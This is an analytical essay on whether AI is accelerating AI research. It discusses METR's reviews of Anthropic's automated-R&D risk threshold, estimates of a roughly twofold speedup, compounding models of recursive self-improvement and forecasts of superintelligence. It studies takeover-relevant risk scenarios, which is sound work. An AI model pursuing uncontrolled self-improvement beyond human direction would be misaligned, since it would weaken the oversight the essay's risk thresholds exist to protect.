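- The company observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
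- The company can plausibly attribute this to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version that METR read was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

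METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

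The data don't show whether the factor is above or below two, because METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The answer could also depend on the baseline. The policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. That period includes the arrival of reasoning models and may combine a slower stretch with a faster one. If so, the fastest sustained rate was higher than METR's average, and the true factor is below 1.9. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

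The policy, however, only requires that Anthropic *expect* a doubling and that the link to AI be plausible. A company would struggle to argue that it is clearly below the threshold if its central estimate is just below a doubling, it finds a higher figure plausible, and it expects its models to keep improving.

METR had criticised an earlier risk report more severely. In that report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also depended substantially on non-public evidence. The report overlooked the possibility that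 AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. The later threshold addresses this possibility, since a company can cross it while people still direct the work.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

Other companies have disclosed less. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that its models were writing about as much of its code as Claude was writing of Anthropic's. But his figure included code that the models had only co-written. In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but has said that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.

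Elon Musk said in March that people were gradually becoming less involved in improving the Grok models made by his company xAI. Google has published measured gains from AlphaEvolve, but they are small. None of these statements gives a company-wide rate of progress to compare with METR's estimate.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because developers have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models train and improve new systems have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps.

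### Will the speedup compound?

Cotra argues that if progress has doubled, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Progress comes from training compute and from algorithms that use it better, and AI researchers mainly speed up the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If they supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

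Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace would then take four times as much labour, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies labour by about ten, close to the factor of twelve that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten.

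Better models should further speed up the researchers, who should then produce better models sooner. Cotra writes that if this continues, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the assessment in much the same way and quotes the writer Benjamin Todd. Extrapolating from Anthropic's automation figures, Todd projects that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

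Suppose again that algorithms used to supply half of all progress. Under Cotra's own assumptions, doubling the pace a second time, to four times the old rate, would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast and labour to increase by a factor of 49, compared with a factor of nine for the first doubling. AI may be able to supply the extra labour, since companies can run more copies of a model and make each copy more capable, but the first doubling does not guarantee a second. The tenfold figure is also an inference from the speedup, and its only direct support comes from staff estimates, which METR has found to be unreliable.

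Some well-informed people expect a much slower process. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on November 27, 2026, three weeks after METR's assessment appeared, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. In February, Kwa had used a simple model to predict that AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032.

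METR's estimate is compatible with Erdil's view, because the speedup might level off when experiments run short of compute or when the remaining work depends on judgment that the models lack. Anthropic considers a similar scenario, in which more compute and data don't produce the ability that separates a great researcher from a competent one. It thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving, but the ability to choose good research directions is among the hardest to measure. Some forecasts of the speedup, though, have already been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

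### The laboratory and the model

METR's findings are good evidence of strong self-improvement if the self is the whole laboratory, including its staff, models and computers. The laboratory doubled its pace, and METR thinks AI made most of the difference. If the laboratory's ability to improve its models had stayed constant, it would have needed some other advantage to speed up that much. For Claude, the self-improvement is indirect, because people set the goals and still do much of the research.

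The faster pace would not be enough to show this without METR's judgment about its cause, because new training methods could also have raised the pace by opening up easy gains. But if ideas were getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, the laboratory must have improved by more than the increase in pace suggests.

The speedup may also come from more compute for experiments. METR excludes faster growth in *training* compute, but a company also needs hardware to test ideas and run its AI agents. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and notes that more revenue pays for more compute. If extra experiments explain part of the speedup, that part is not evidence of a better improver.

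If the self is Claude, the case is much weaker. Later Claude models are clearly better than earlier ones at improving at least one kind of program, with the speedup rising from 3-fold to 52-fold. But this counts as self-improvement only to the extent that Claude produced the gain in ability. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". For now, Claude has become better at improving programs mainly because people, with a great deal of help from Claude, keep building better versions of it.

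Anthropic could test whether its laboratory has become better at improving AI with an improver swap, in which one research team uses the Claude of October 2025 and another uses the newest version. To test Claude itself, Anthropic could add two groups in which the same models work without people. All four groups could have three months to reduce the compute that the same training method needs for a mid-sized model. If the newer model beat the older one when both worked alone, Claude itself would have become better at improving training methods.

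Such an experiment would be expensive, and it might be hard to find people willing to use the older model. When METR (2026) ran trials in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trials therefore left out some of the work that AI helps with most. A company could assign the projects itself, but some of its researchers would have to use year-old tools for three months while its competitors used their newest ones.
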